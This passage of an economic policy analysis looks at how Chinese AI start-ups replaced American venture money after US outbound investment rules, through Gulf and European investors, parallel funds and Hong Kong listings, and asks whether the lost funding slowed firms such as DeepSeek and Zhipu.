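Navas and Gao reported in 2023 that Chinese fund managers were already approaching investors in the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and expected this money to limit the effect of the American withdrawal. In one case, a fund belonging to the oil company Saudi Aramco invested in the Chinese model developer Zhipu in 2024. Bertelsmann, a European company, planned in 2023 to invest in Chinese start-ups.

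Rounds with a non-domestic investor still raise modest totals. They grew from about $0.3 billion in 2023, or 3.7 percent of Chinese AI investment, to about $0.7 billion, or 7.1 percent, in 2025. The share jumped to 21.6 percent in early 2026 because of a few large rounds, as only about eight of 286 deals (2.9 percent) included a non-domestic investor. The note does not break down these investors by country, so its figures would not distinguish an American investor buying into an AI software company from a Saudi fund replacing an American investor.

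Foreign investors may also be changing how they invest. Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (2026) describes a shift from offshore dollar funds to partnerships between multinational venture firms and funds backed by Chinese local governments. For example, a German manufacturer could offer a start-up industrial contacts while a city government supplied most of the cash. Such a partnership would replace more of what American investors provided than state money alone could.

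The dollar's share of funding fell from 39 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2022, according to Contrary Research. That share may be a poor guide to foreign involvement, because some foreigners invest in renminbi and some dollar funds have few American limited partners.

#### Parallel funds for Americans

A venture firm can also keep its American limited partners by running two funds, one with American investors and one without. Both might invest in a Chinese software company that the rules do not cover, while only the second invests in a chip designer. The firm's total capital need not shrink, because the American money can go into permitted deals and the other investors' money can fund the rest.

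There appear to be no public figures on how common these arrangements are. Such figures would matter in testing for a chilling effect, because an American endowment that switched to a fund of this kind could stop investing in chips completely without reducing its total commitment to China.

#### Listings in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's stock market has given Chinese AI companies another way to raise foreign money. In January 2026 the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed there within eight days of each other, raising a combined $2.4 billion. Tng and George attribute the timing to faster approvals in Hong Kong, a recovery in share prices and political pressure that had steered Chinese companies away from New York.

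Once such shares trade, the 2025 rule generally lets Americans buy them, though a separate US blacklist may still forbid buying a particular company's shares. The rule would have barred an American venture fund from buying a private stake in Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it would not stop an American mutual fund from buying Zhipu's listed shares.

A mutual fund provides none of the help that the rule targets, so this is less of a loophole than it looks. Bauerle Danzman also argued that blocking passive investment would do little to slow Chinese technology, because money is interchangeable and stock markets outside the United States were worth about $62.8 trillion.

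Listings help private investors indirectly. A venture fund that can sell its shares in Hong Kong has less need for an American buyer, which reduces one of the outbound rule's main disadvantages for investors. It can then put the proceeds into younger companies. The recovery in listings could therefore make the rule less of a deterrent to investors in London or Tokyo, even though no American puts money into a private round.

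### Did less foreign money slow Chinese AI companies?

The leading Chinese developers no longer seem short of investors. DeepSeek had raised a record $7.4 billion by June 2026, according to *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026). In October it was seeking at least $12 billion more with support from Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). One Chinese fund manager told Yicai Global that start-ups now quote investors different prices depending on whether they sign within three days, a week or a month.

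Chinese AI startups still have only about a tenth as much money as their American rivals, but their models are just months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026). This suggests that money has not been the main constraint so far, although Yap considers the shortage of funding a serious obstacle. More money might have closed the remaining gap, but export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy with it. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier American controls.

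DeepSeek is also a poor test of whether foreign venture capital matters, because it never depended on the investors who left. A Chinese hedge fund run by its founder paid for its early work. Similarly, large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their AI teams' models with profits from their other businesses.

Smaller companies are more likely to have suffered. By 2025 the funding market had shrunk to about a third of its former size, and some companies that needed a first large round between 2022 and 2025 probably scaled back their plans or closed before the 2026 boom. Foreign investors had supplied part of the money that disappeared, but Chinese private investors had retreated too, and nobody has shown how many of these companies would have survived if American investors had stayed.
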